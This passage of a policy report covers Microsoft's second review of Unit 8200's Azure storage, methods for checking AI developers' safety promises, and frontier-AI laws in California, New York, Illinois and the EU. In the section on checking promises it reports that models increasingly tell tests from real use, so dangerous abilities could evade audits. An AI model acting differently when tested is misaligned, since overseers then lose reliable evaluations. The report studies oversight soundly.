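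That gap doesn't explain what Microsoft missed, because the data was reportedly on its own cloud. On 6 August The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) describes vast quantities of calls intercepted daily from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft started a second review, run by the law firm Covington & Burling. This time it found evidence that supported the reporting, including records of how much Azure storage the Israeli defence ministry used in the Netherlands.

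In the second review, investigators relied on Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements and emails, and opened none of the ministry's files, because the company promises not to read customers' data. Many of those records presumably existed during the first review, but The Guardian's report gave investigators a specific place, unit and use to look for. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked The Guardian, and told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that some of the newspaper's sources were outside the company and had information that Microsoft could not access.

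The discovery came too late to stop the surveillance. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the report, according to Guardian reporting reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft cut off the services on 25 September, seven weeks after the report. Microsoft enforced its own limit, but that may not protect the people under surveillance if Unit 8200 can use another supplier.

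In June 2026, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* announced stricter checks before national security contracts and a way for employees to report concerns anonymously. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) notes that the summary omits the departure of Microsoft's Israel chief and several other managers. According to the Israeli newspaper Globes, the company had investigated whether its Israeli branch was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. If the branch hid what it knew, headquarters lacked information for reasons unrelated to encryption or customer privacy.

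IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* concludes that journalism made Microsoft act, not criticism by its staff. Someone still had to talk to the journalists. A leak can reveal a purpose that no classifier could detect, but only if someone knows about it, objects and is willing to take the risk. Nobody can estimate how many similar uses have never been leaked.

### Checking a developer's own promises

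AI developers' promises about their own work are easier to check than limits on military use, because most of the evidence belongs to one company and little of it is classified. Even so, the available methods each detect different failures.

| Method | What it can detect | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | Late or missing documents, changed wording, problems the company admits | Anything the company leaves out |
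| Outside audits | Required steps that staff skipped, records that contradict public claims | Weak rules that staff followed correctly |
| Embedded evaluators | Informal decisions, and changes between published reports | Work outside the agreed access |
| Protected whistleblowers | Private reinterpretations, pressure from managers, concealment | Problems that no employee notices or dares to report |
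| Monitoring of computing power | A very large training run during a promised pause | What the training is for, and improvements that need little computing |

Self-reports take few resources to produce and have revealed failures, such as Anthropic's late testing. But outsiders learn only about failures a company recognises and decides to publish.

An audit can establish whether a required test took place without establishing whether the test measured the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that full disclosure can therefore fail to restore oversight. A statistician can check a simple sentencing program if the company reveals how it works, but a frontier model may behave differently when it detects a test. Rost compared only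 six arrangements, was the only rater, and acknowledges that weak institutions might explain the pattern just as well as capable models do. Auditors can partly compensate for models' ability to detect tests by comparing test results with logs of real use.

Embedded evaluators can ask why a team changed a threshold or cancelled a test, which a yearly auditor may never hear about. But they depend on their host for access and may hesitate to risk losing it. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had an advantage because an insurer and other chief executives saw its grades. An evaluator whose only sanction is a critical report needs the freedom to publish it.

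Whistleblowers are especially useful for detecting when a developer or military reinterprets its own rules, because an email in which someone explains that a rule "doesn't really apply here" would rarely appear in a public report. But whistleblowers may misunderstand another team's decision, so their claims need checking against documents.

Monitoring computing power could help verify a promise to stop a large training run. Cloud providers, chip records or power use could show that a data centre was busy, but the centre might be serving customers instead of training a model. Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly improve models after the initial training. A company could therefore respect a limit on large runs and still make a model considerably more capable.

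### Promises that became legal duties

California turned some of these promises into law with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) gives 1 January 2026 as the law's effective date. Large developers must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. Those that fail to do so face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to a California Legislature bill analysis, and only the state's attorney general can seek them.

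*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) concerns catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a military operation that broke a supplier's usage policy but no law.

California also protects employees who report serious dangers, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who discovered a forbidden contract might not qualify. Developers must report critical incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks of using their models internally. *California SB 53* exempts such reports from public-records requests. This may make the reports franker, but outsiders have to trust officials to act on them.

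The law increases the consequences of a breach but still lets developers revise their frameworks. A developer that substantially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, so it could loosen a rule and act on the change before explaining it.

New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) predicts that the laws will work as a national standard in practice, because large developers operate in all three states.

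| Law | When it applies | Maximum penalty | Required outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | From 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure and whistleblower rules from 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Yearly |
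| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | No yearly audit, but the European Commission can evaluate models |

Illinois largely combined the stricter parts of the other two state laws, according to DLA Piper (2026). It copied California's whistleblower protections, which New York's law lacks, and added the audits. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier California proposals also included outside audits, but SB 53 left them out.

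The audit requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. The auditor must see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

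Cooley (2026) describes this, perhaps optimistically, as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the audit as covering compliance with the law and the company's internal controls. An auditor could confirm that staff followed a framework without judging whether the framework was any good. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. DLA Piper mentions a proposal for the federal government to license and oversee such auditors, which could reduce this conflict of interest.

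The EU AI Act depends least on companies' promises, because it requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents, whatever the providers' own frameworks say. The act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it adds little to the limits in contracts with armed forces. A general-purpose model sold to ordinary customers is still covered even if an army also uses it.

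The size of the fines matters as much as the duties. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, a fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million, whereas $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. A single fine under the state laws would hardly deter such a company from releasing a valuable model, though a lawsuit could also expose internal documents and frighten customers.

There has been little enforcement so far. No court appears to have ruled that a developer broke its own framework, and California has apparently taken no public action over GPT-5.3-Codex, the subject of the clearest dispute about a framework's wording. The European Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and it appears to have announced no such fines since.

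### Whether liability makes companies promise less

If a company can be fined for breaking its framework, its lawyers have a reason to replace "we will pause" with "we may consider pausing". California's approach seems especially open to this because much of what it enforces is the developer's own wording.

Most of the weakening so far came before the law, so it is hard to blame on the law. Between February and May 2025, Google deleted its list of forbidden applications, OpenAI added its clause on rivals, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard. Newsom signed SB 53 months later. The companies may have expected a law like it, but competition explains the changes at least as well, and several of them cited it as their reason.

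Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, which makes the decision look more suspicious. Concern about liability for breaking the pledge may have contributed. But Anthropic gave other reasons, and the same policy rewrite added regular risk reports and more outside review, which are new promises it could break.

OpenAI's conduct is evidence against a strong effect. It kept its framework's instruction to halt after the law took effect, even as its models approached the Critical threshold. But it read an ambiguous safeguard narrowly when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Liability may therefore encourage companies to reinterpret a promise more than to delete it, because a deletion is easy to notice and a disputed reading gives them a defence. One company's behaviour can't establish this, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to prefer the narrow reading anyway.

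Small fines should also have little effect on what companies promise. If $1 million is too little to stop a profitable release, it is probably too little to make a company give up a promise that wins it customers and staff. The EU's fines give lawyers more reason for caution, but a company can't avoid the act's basic duties by promising less.

Researchers could test the worry better by comparing developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold. They would score how vague each company's promises were before and after the laws took effect, and check whether vagueness increased more at the larger companies. But very few companies are near the threshold, and many of the smaller ones hope to cross it, so they may already write their promises with the law in mind.
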